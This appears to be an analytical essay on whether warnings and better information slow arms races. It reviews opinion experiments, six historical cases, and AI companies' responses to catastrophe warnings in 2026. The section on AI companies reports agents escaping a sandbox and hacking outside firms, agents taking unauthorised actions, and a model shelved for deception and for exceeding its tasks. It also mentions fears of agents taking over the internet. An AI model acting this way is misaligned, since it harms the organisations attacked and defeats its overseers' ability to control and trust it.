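Short messages about catastrophe can raise concern slightly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing.

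In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The rise was similar in the third experiment, at 0.25 points. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points and was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which people rated as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

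These changes are small, and they concern what AI could do more than whether anyone should slow down. An older experiment was about racing itself. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), researchers at GovAI, an AI governance group, told Americans that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some participants then read a short article. One version urged the United States to invest heavily and stay ahead. Two others warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other quoting Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all.

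The article quoting Musk caused a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if doing so made an arms race worse. The other two articles had little effect, and none of the three clearly raised support for cooperating with China. This may be partly because many people saw no conflict between the two policies. Agreement with one was almost uncorrelated with agreement with the other (−0.05), so a message could increase support for cooperation without reducing support for racing.

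Both studies measured opinions only once, in the same sitting as the message, so they cannot show whether the effects lasted. No newer randomised test of an arms-race message seems to have appeared, although AI and relations with China have changed a great deal since then.

Campaigners have also compared different messages. In a test with 1,063 people, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that existential risk was the least effective theme, while jobs and children were the most effective. The paper's explanation is that people avoid thinking about their own death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

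An actual incident may get around some of these obstacles. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of American focus groups in which participants reacted to a script about AI. In July, the script relied on warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. By August, the full story had emerged of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", a closed test environment, and hacked others. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story, and participants took the future dangers much more seriously. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

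This fits what the sceptics in FRI's debate said would persuade them, and it counts somewhat against Tan's prediction that warning shots will fail, at least with public opinion. But both rounds involved small groups, and the firm also changed other parts of the script, so the story may not explain the whole effect. Participants in the first round had also supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the public may not need to believe in the worst risks to support rules against them.

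A longer and more personal appeal can produce larger changes, at least among people who choose to hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70% at an event about existential risk at Harvard University. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of being in a room full of worried people. The audience's median before the event was also already ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023.

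### Whose beliefs, and beliefs about whom?

A developer's decision to race depends on its leaders' estimates of the risk, but those leaders have rarely been surveyed. Staff petitions and executives' public statements show what some insiders are willing to sign or say, but not what a typical manager believes. Officials are almost as hard to study. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found only one earlier survey of American policymakers' opinions on AI, in which 690 local officials answered questions about uses such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery. Local officials do not set the pace of frontier AI, and there seems to be no comparable survey of national leaders in the United States or China.

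A leader who thinks AI is very dangerous may still race to build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation but has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. A message that doubled his estimate of the danger would not change that reason.

Changing the game would require changing what decision-makers believe about their rivals, and the evidence on those beliefs is the thinnest. No published survey appears to have asked American and Chinese decision-makers how worried they think the other side is. The closest substitutes are surveys of how the public views the rival's progress. Pew Research Center found that Americans are three times as likely to say China is ahead in AI as to say the United States is, though many are unsure. The strongest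 public models come from American companies. If people wrongly believe their country is behind, they may press their government to hurry.

Journalists and analysts have suggested that Washington also misreads China's intentions. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the idea of a race may rest on misconceptions about what China is trying to do with AI. Some people who promote the idea believe it, while others want government contracts or looser regulation. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America called it an open secret in Washington that almost any proposal can succeed if its backers mention China. If Washington does misread China's intentions, accurate information about China's priorities might do more to slow the race than another warning about the technology. But this kind of reporting cannot establish what Chinese leaders believe, or what American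 leaders privately think Chinese leaders believe.

Some of the conservative men in Engagious' focus groups described a problem much like the one in the models. They worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same, yet most of them supported a binding international agreement. Better evidence of the danger would not have answered their objection, because they wanted some assurance about China.

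## The historical record of earlier arms races and shared dangers

Governments faced similar doubts about their rivals during the Second World War and the Cold War. In three of the cases below, one side misjudged what the other was building, and in the other three, scientists warned of a danger to both sides. Declassified records and participants' accounts show roughly when the information reached decision-makers and what they did next.

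### The German atomic bomb

Late in 1938, the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium atoms can split. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how the physicist Leo Szilard, who had kept the idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret for years, tried to persuade colleagues not to publish further findings. A French team published anyway. On 29 April 1939, the New York Times reported that huge explosions might be possible, and on the same day Germany held a secret meeting that led to a nuclear project.

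American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who led the atomic research in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no intelligence about the German project and had assumed that the Germans were as capable as the Americans.

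At about the same time, Germany decided not to make the bomb a priority. The Germans thought it would take an immense effort that they could not manage in wartime, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They underestimated the Americans and saw no need to hurry, even as the Americans sped up because they overestimated Germany. Historians still argue about the German scientists' aims. Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, maintains that theirs was a real weapons programme, but it never grew beyond research.

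The Allies learned this gradually. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress, partly because it had found no sign of the factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, replied in January 1944 that the evidence was "indirect and negative" and that the United States could not safely rely on it. In November 1944, an Allied team searching captured laboratories in Strasbourg found documents showing that Germany had no bomb. The discovery came eight months before the first American test, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

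The work continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory that December because his reason for being there had gone, and Wellerstein writes that no other scientist did the same. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls that like-minded colleagues most often stayed because they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. Security officers also forbade him to discuss his decision, so he could not use the news to persuade anyone else.

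By then the project no longer depended on the German threat. Rotblat remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The United States had also invested heavily, spending about $1.8 billion on the bomb in the last three years of the programme, by Ord's figures, compared with $15 million in the three years before.

The war itself could explain much of this. The United States was still fighting Japan, and a new weapon was useful whether or not Germany had one. Wellerstein adds that doubt was convenient for Groves, because even a small chance of a German bomb could justify almost anything. The British conclusion might have had more effect if the Americans had received and believed it in 1942, before they moved from research to production.

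### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American officials began to fear that the Soviets would soon have enough missiles to destroy most American bombers on the ground. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, Kennedy warned that the "gap" would be most critical from 1960 to 1964.

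The table compares two official American estimates with the number of ICBM launchers the Soviets actually had. The figures come from an internal CIA history, *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), and from the later of the two estimates, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force disagreed with the other agencies on both estimates.

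| Date | February 1960 estimate | Air Force view, February 1960 | September 1961 estimate | Air Force view, September 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (in September) | about 50 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | – | about 100 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | about 250 | 91 |

The first estimate was far too high because analysts saw the Soviets repeatedly testing their first ICBM and assumed they would deploy it widely. But the missile was too cumbersome, and Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few while they developed a smaller one.

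In early 1960, a working group examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. CIA analysts calculated that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers and were puzzled to find no trace of them. The Air Force instead took the lack of evidence to mean that American intelligence was missing the missiles. It also stood to gain from a high estimate, since a larger Soviet force would justify a larger American one.

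Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting in 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. At the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali said that Khrushchev knew the Soviets were behind and feared that the Americans would take advantage. Another historian, John Prados, said that a Soviet spy on the staff of the American Joint Chiefs had access to the intelligence estimates, so Khrushchev could find out what the Americans believed. But the bluff gave the Americans a reason to build more missiles, which left the Soviets further behind.

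In May 1960, Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane on its way to photograph suspected missile sites. Spy planes had by then photographed only part of the Soviet Union. That August, a satellite returned the first usable pictures from orbit. In 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that the missile gap was a hoax, and satellites photographed the first launch complexes under construction. By September, American intelligence had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be.

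Much of this came too late for the 1960 election, in which Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap. According to the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment*, the outgoing government could not publicly refute the claim without revealing how it spied on the Soviets.

The United States still went on to build about 1,000 ICBMs after the correction. Naftali says that when Kennedy asked why it needed so many, the answer was political: nobody wanted to risk the Soviets starting a major programme that would put them ahead four years later. The satellites had shown how many missiles the Soviets had, but not how many they would build. Even the September estimate, which got the 1963 figure about right, held that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable.

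Some people did change their minds about Soviet intentions. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, reasoned that a country bent on world conquest would have built far more than four missiles when it had the chance. *Are you really in a race?*, an online essay about mistaken arms races, quotes him saying that news of the missile count "virtually demolished" the premise of several years' work. Soviet restraint might have reassured more Americans if Khrushchev had not hidden it.

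In October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, the U.S. deputy secretary of defense, announced in a speech that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union. Gilpatric later told the broadcaster WGBH that the administration wanted to reassure its allies and, after its failed invasion of Cuba that April, to show Khrushchev that it did not feel weak.

Naftali believes the speech backfired. In his account, Khrushchev, now exposed as the weaker party, put pressure on the Americans around the world, which led to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The two countries were already in conflict over Berlin and Cuba, so the speech was at most one cause. Naftali also notes that nobody in the administration seems to have suggested telling Khrushchev privately, although the Kennedys had a back channel to him.

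### The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. In 1972, it joined the Soviet Union and others in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or producing such weapons but does not provide for inspections.

A year later, the Soviet Union established Biopreparat, which developed biological weapons under the cover of a civilian drug and vaccine company. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* counts about forty research and production facilities. Ken Alibek, a former senior official there, writes in *Biohazard* that in the twenty years after the Soviet Union endorsed the convention, it built the world's largest and most advanced biological warfare establishment.

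*Are you really in a race?* argues that Soviet leaders cheated at least partly because they thought the United States was ahead in genetics and assumed that it would cheat too. In fact, the Americans had destroyed their weapons, and the secret programme Moscow suspected did not exist. Western governments, in turn, did not know the extent of the Soviet programme.

The American and British governments learned of the Soviet violations in 1989, seventeen years after the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a leading scientist in the programme, defected to Britain. The Guardian (2001) reports that this led the American and British leaders to challenge Mikhail Gorbachev, by then the Soviet leader, about the violations. In the formal models of hidden progress, firms that see only a moderate danger cannot sustain restraint if cheating goes unnoticed for long, and no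 one had arranged inspections to detect cheating under the convention.

American openness may even have helped the Soviet programme. In the 1970s, the United States declassified many documents about its former weapons. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a small Soviet bomb for spreading germs closely resembled an American design from those files. The documents apparently gave Soviet engineers useful information without convincing Soviet leaders that the Americans had stopped.

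It is hard to tell how far Soviet leaders acted out of fear. Inspections of American laboratories might have removed that fear if it was their main motive. But if they wanted a weapon that their rival had given up, inspections would only have confirmed the opportunity, and their decision would have depended on the risk of being caught. The programme also had many backers at home, who might have kept it going whatever the Americans did. Alibek lists the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the KGB among the institutions involved.

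### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

Above-ground nuclear explosions scatter radioactive particles, or fallout, over the testing country and others. The United States and the Soviet Union informally stopped testing in 1958. The Soviets resumed in September 1961, and the Americans followed two weeks later. The Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* credits public concern about fallout with finally forcing the governments to negotiate a treaty.

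Diplomats had been trying to agree on a nuclear test ban since 1958, and the main obstacle was verification. Instruments in other countries can detect tests in the atmosphere, but at the time it was hard to tell a small underground test from an earthquake. Western governments therefore wanted inspections on Soviet territory, which worried the Soviets.

In July 1963, Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. This removed the need for inspections, and the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* says the negotiators then needed only 12 days. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial (or Limited) Test Ban Treaty that August, banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

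Fallout may not have been the decisive reason. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation emphasises the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged private letters about a test ban. The crisis would help explain the timing, because years of talks had already failed while the dangers of fallout were well known. But fear of war does not explain why the treaty banned exactly those tests that produced the most fallout. Both dangers probably mattered, as did the parties' ability to check this kind of ban from a distance.

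The treaty reduced fallout, but both superpowers went on developing nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, concludes that the treaty helped them do so by making underground tests routine. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, agrees that it did little to limit the superpowers' arms race, but he thinks it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries because testing underground costs much more. France and China did not sign the treaty.

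Some underground tests also leaked radioactive gas across borders. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) reports that the two superpowers tacitly agreed to keep their disputes about these leaks secret. They evidently wanted to protect the treaty, but the secrecy hid some of the remaining danger from the public that had asked for the treaty.

### Nuclear winter

In 1983, Carl Sagan and other American scientists warned that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block sunlight, cool the Earth and ruin harvests far from the fighting. If they were right, a country that launched a successful surprise attack might starve even if nobody fired back.

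The American government took nuclear winter seriously enough to study it. Documents from the National Security Archive (2022) include a February 1984 military briefing that describes "atmospheric trauma" and a 1988 interagency study that projected severe disruption to food supplies. President Ronald Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible". Retro Report has footage of him mentioning it in February 1985 when explaining why nobody could win a full nuclear war.

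There is less evidence about the Soviet side. In December 1984, American intelligence agencies reported that they understood Soviet research on nuclear winter fairly well and knew what Soviet leaders said about it in public, but that the leaders' private views were "not known" (*The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984*, declassified text, The Black Vault). The physicist Frank von Hippel told Retro Report that Gorbachev later said the research had increased his concern about nuclear war and the arms race. In response to such claims, the blog Sovietologist (2008) argues that scientists had been calling nuclear war a terrible idea since the 1940s. The blogger had never seen evidence that nuclear winter influenced Soviet strategy.

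These accounts are compatible, because a leader can worry more without changing military plans. In December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the first treaty to eliminate an entire class of nuclear weapons. It covered only ground-launched missiles of shorter and intermediate range, and left in place the long-range arsenals that could have caused a nuclear winter on their own. Gorbachev also wanted better relations with the West and relief from the cost of the arms race, so the treaty is weak evidence that climate research changed policy.

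The warning also gave neither side much reason to stop building weapons. It made a first strike less attractive, since the attacker would suffer too. But both countries already had thousands of warheads, so adding one more increased the risk only slightly.

Distrust weakened the message further, because many people in the West suspected the Soviet government of promoting the theory to turn Western opinion against new weapons. That suspicion has lasted. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *The Kremlin's pipe dream* calls the theory part of a KGB disinformation operation and warns that Russia planned to revive the fear of nuclear winter in 2025. If a government exploits a true warning, its rivals have more reason to dismiss the evidence.

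### Ozone and the Montreal Protocol

In the 1970s, scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to cut production. By 2010, they had phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*.

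Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol before the science was certain. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, described the evidence at the time in testimony to the US Senate (Benedick, 2005). Models predicted no global ozone loss for at least twenty years at existing levels of emissions, and measurements showed less ultraviolet radiation reaching the ground, not more. Researchers had recently found a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, but most scientists considered it an anomaly that might have a natural cause.

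Maxwell (1997) writes that diplomats attributed governments' action on CFCs to a new environmental awareness, while the chemical companies said they had merely followed the science. Maxwell gives more weight to the economic interests of DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, to alarm over the ozone hole, and to the threat of regulation in the United States. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, also finds that DuPont and its British competitor ICI helped shape governments' positions.

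DuPont had a head start on substitutes. Dialogue Earth reports that the company identified the leading one, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. A ban would therefore cost DuPont some sales of an old product but create a market for a new one. Yet the company did not immediately support a ban. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to the Senate that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts.

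The agreement itself probably made restraint easier. Dugoua (2021) compared research on CFC substitutes with research on molecules that had similar uses but no connection with ozone. After governments signed the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% relative to the comparison group, and scientific articles rose by 500%. Companies had more reason to look for alternatives once they knew their competitors would need them too. The basic substitute was known before the treaty, but much of the work that made a complete phase-out practical may have come afterwards.

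Cost also helps explain why agreement on one shared danger does not carry over to another. Reagan was pleased to ratify the ozone treaty, but the United States later refused to join the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, saying it would seriously harm the economy (Sunstein, 2007, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*).

Unlike the students in the Magdeburg experiment, governments in 1987 cooperated without knowing exactly where the danger began. It helped that CFCs were fairly easy to give up, and that the treaty restricted trade in them with countries that didn't join, which made it costly to leave the work to others.

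### What the cases have in common

The table compares the six cases on four points. For the first three, "danger" means the rival's programme.

| Case | Was the danger visible? | Did both sides trust the evidence? | Could they check compliance? | What would restraint cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | Not until Allied troops reached the laboratories | Groves doubted the British reports | There was no agreement to check | A powerful weapon in wartime |
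| Missile gap | Only from 1961, by satellite | Most American agencies did, but not the Air Force | There was no agreement, but satellites could count launchers | The risk of falling behind later, and votes at home |
| Biological weapons | Not fully until 1989 | Soviet leaders reportedly doubted that the Americans had disarmed | No | A weapon that Soviet leaders thought their rival was keeping |
| Fallout | Yes, instruments could measure it | Largely | Yes, once they left out underground tests | Little, since testing could continue underground |
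| Nuclear winter | No, it existed only in models | Many in the West suspected propaganda | Partly, by counting missiles | Much of the nuclear arsenal |
| Ozone | Partly | Enough to act, despite doubts | Largely, through production and trade figures | Little, and less as substitutes improved |

The two agreements that worked best, on fallout and ozone, required countries to give up little and were fairly easy to check. They also dealt with harm that grew with each country's own activity, so each country could reduce it by cutting back. Seeing the danger clearly seems to have mattered less. The ozone treaty came before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole, and the American missile programme carried on after satellites had revealed how few missiles the Soviets had.

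Accurate information about the rival did not stop a race in any of the first three cases. In two of them, it arrived after the United States had built large organisations with other reasons to continue. In the third, Soviet leaders do not seem to have believed it. The result might have been different if reliable information had come before anyone made a large commitment. Even then, each side would have needed some assurance about what its rival would do next, which a count of existing weapons cannot provide.

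A selection of six cases can easily mislead. The first three are well known partly because somebody was badly wrong, and listing such cases together makes arms races look like misunderstandings. *Are you really in a race?* acknowledges that countries have also underestimated their rivals. For example, American analysts expected the Soviets to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but they tested one in 1949, four years after the Americans. Better information about the Soviet programme would have given the United States more reason to hurry.

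The cases also cannot show which of the four points matters most. Even if each point were a simple yes or no, there would be 16 possible combinations, and six cases could cover at most six. Low cost and easy checking occurred together in both successes, so either alone might have been enough. The cases are not independent either, because the United States took part in all six, the Soviet Union was its main rival in four, and the Cuban Missile Crisis may have resulted from one case and helped cause another.

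The records also omit programmes that stayed secret, and participants often explained their choices many years later. Rotblat's account of why colleagues stayed at Los Alamos, for instance, dates from four decades later.

Ord warns against using the history of the atomic bomb as a guide to later technologies, which may involve competing companies and are not necessarily weapons. AI also differs in what outsiders can see. Satellite photographs could show that a missile launcher existed. Today they can show a data centre, but not the model training inside it or the precautions its developers are taking.

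## How AI companies have responded to warnings

AI companies have heard public warnings of catastrophe since 2023, and in 2026 they issued some of the most alarming ones. Their response is an uncontrolled test of whether awareness changes conduct, because other conditions changed over the same period. AI systems became far more capable, some of these systems attacked outside companies, the US government became involved in releases, and Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. Any of these changes could have made a company slow down or speed up, regardless of what its leaders believed about the danger.

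### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched an AI company, xAI, a few months later. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement committed them to nothing specific, so they could sign it without changing what their companies did.

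In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time. Models then, he says, could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, the companies did not need to be more afraid, because a pause would have improved safety very little. The argument also suits his own company, which was then trying to catch up with OpenAI.

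### Anthropic's warnings and OpenAI's admission

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Altman dismissed this warning as "fear-based marketing". On 4 June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. It also called for a way to pause development worldwide, becoming the first frontier laboratory to do so explicitly, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

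As an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai explains, Anthropic wanted laboratories in several countries to stop together and check on one another. A company that stopped alone would fall behind without making anyone much safer. The analysis also treats the proposal as part of a safety narrative that Anthropic had been building for years.

Meanwhile, companies were weakening their existing promises. In February, Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that critics later cited that decision in a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". In July, the Future of Life Institute found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments even as their models grew more powerful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities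 grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face and at least one other company, Modal Labs. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. He said on a podcast that AI development might have to slow down so that society could adapt. Amodei later cited the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting the whole industry to slow down.

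OpenAI's admission swayed Amodei, while Anthropic's April warning had not impressed Altman. Fearon's account of signalling suggests one reason. Rivals had grounds to discount the April warning because it also advertised how good Anthropic's model was. OpenAI's admission was embarrassing, and the companies its agents had attacked could confirm it. But Amodei may simply have been easier to convince, since he had been warning about AI for years.

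### What the employees' petition made public

The petition *Pacing the Frontier* appeared about a week after OpenAI's admission. It calls for an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A public list of names is well suited to this, but nearly a quarter of the signers (267 of 1,134) were anonymous in an early copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

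The petition showed every company that senior people at its rivals were worried, but not whether those rivals would hold back if the others did. Nor did it show what share of employees were worried, because nobody counted those who chose not to sign. People within a company can also disagree. The chief scientist of Meta AI signed in July, but by 10 August Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, had published a 6,500-word essay arguing that worries about AI often overlook its benefits, according to an Axios newsletter.

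Leaders who accepted that powerful AI was dangerous also disagreed about how to make it safe. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes companies lobbying Washington with rival plans for superintelligence. Some companies proposed spreading powerful AI widely to make it safer, while others proposed containing it. A company that thinks wide access makes people safer can take a warning seriously and still want to release its models quickly.

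### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wanted to slow down because of the Hugging Face incident and because AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet. He thought companies could greatly reduce the risk if they delayed critical levels of capability by even a year or two and used the time for safety research.

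He proposed that:

- every frontier company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators immediately. Its commitment did not depend on what its rivals did, but most of the slowing down would.

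Altman replied the same day. In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he agreed about the need to slow down and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Hassabis had already said in January that he would favour a pause if all the other big companies joined. Public agreement between rivals on this scale was new, but it required little of them. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) notes that President Trump rejected the idea within days and that neither Altman nor Musk had since spoken up for it.

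Critics had been questioning Amodei's motives for some time. In August, the investor David Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

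Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale, which went ahead in November.

None of this shows that Amodei is insincere. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader has more reason than a laggard to favour a pause, even when both see the same danger. A sincere leader and one that only wanted to protect its position might therefore make the same proposal, though they would differ in what they were willing to give up for it.

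### How much the companies slowed down

In August, OpenAI paused some work on its next model, Astra, after finding that it posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training and security testing because its agents had taken unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that the training pause lasted several weeks.

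*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, had proposed that a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause and tell the others, who would then pause related work too. In the summer of 2026, each company instead decided for itself. Anthropic announced its pause after the fact, so OpenAI could not respond by extending its own pause. Fudenberg and Koh model this problem of delayed news.

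OpenAI made a larger sacrifice in September. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had abandoned the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

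This is some of the clearest evidence that information about a hazard changed what a company did. It is weaker evidence that the company was slowing down for safety in general, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares, and another incident like the one in July could have been expensive.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, eight weeks after Amodei's essay, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. The releases are consistent with the essay, in which Amodei wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. They also reveal little about how fast the companies were moving, since both had stronger unreleased models. The Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes a chart from Anthropic with internal models from August,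 September and November. The November model scored much higher than Fable 5.2. Anthropic was therefore still making large advances two months after Amodei had called for slower ones.

On 30 November, Amodei announced two further steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. After training any model that advanced the frontier, it would also wait 14 days before using that model for research into making future models more capable. The table compares the length of these measures with earlier ones.

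| Company | What it slowed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training, after the Hugging Face incident | Two weeks |
| Anthropic | Training of some unreleased models, after its own incidents | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | The next Astra release, from October to mid-November | Roughly two to six weeks |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, from November to January | At least six weeks |
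| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days |

These measures show that a company can slow down by a few weeks on its own, although the petition's signers doubted that any could. Amodei wanted to gain a year or two, and he still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

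The two steps from November are better evidence of pacing than the shelved model, because they delay research, while shelving the model only kept a faulty product off the market. But they are small steps, since Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long as Anthropic's own (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors seem not to have expected the delays to cost much.

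The mathematician Häggström had earlier compared the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he took Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he revises that figure to 85 after reading the second essay. If, as he supposes it might, AI needs six more generations to reach decisive levels of capability, 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, and Anthropic's older models could continue the research during each wait. Amodei calls the waits an experiment and "a first small step".

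### Evaluators inside the companies

By late November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, an arrangement much like the one Fudenberg and Koh suggest. The evaluators' job is to check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because governments can impose serious penalties.

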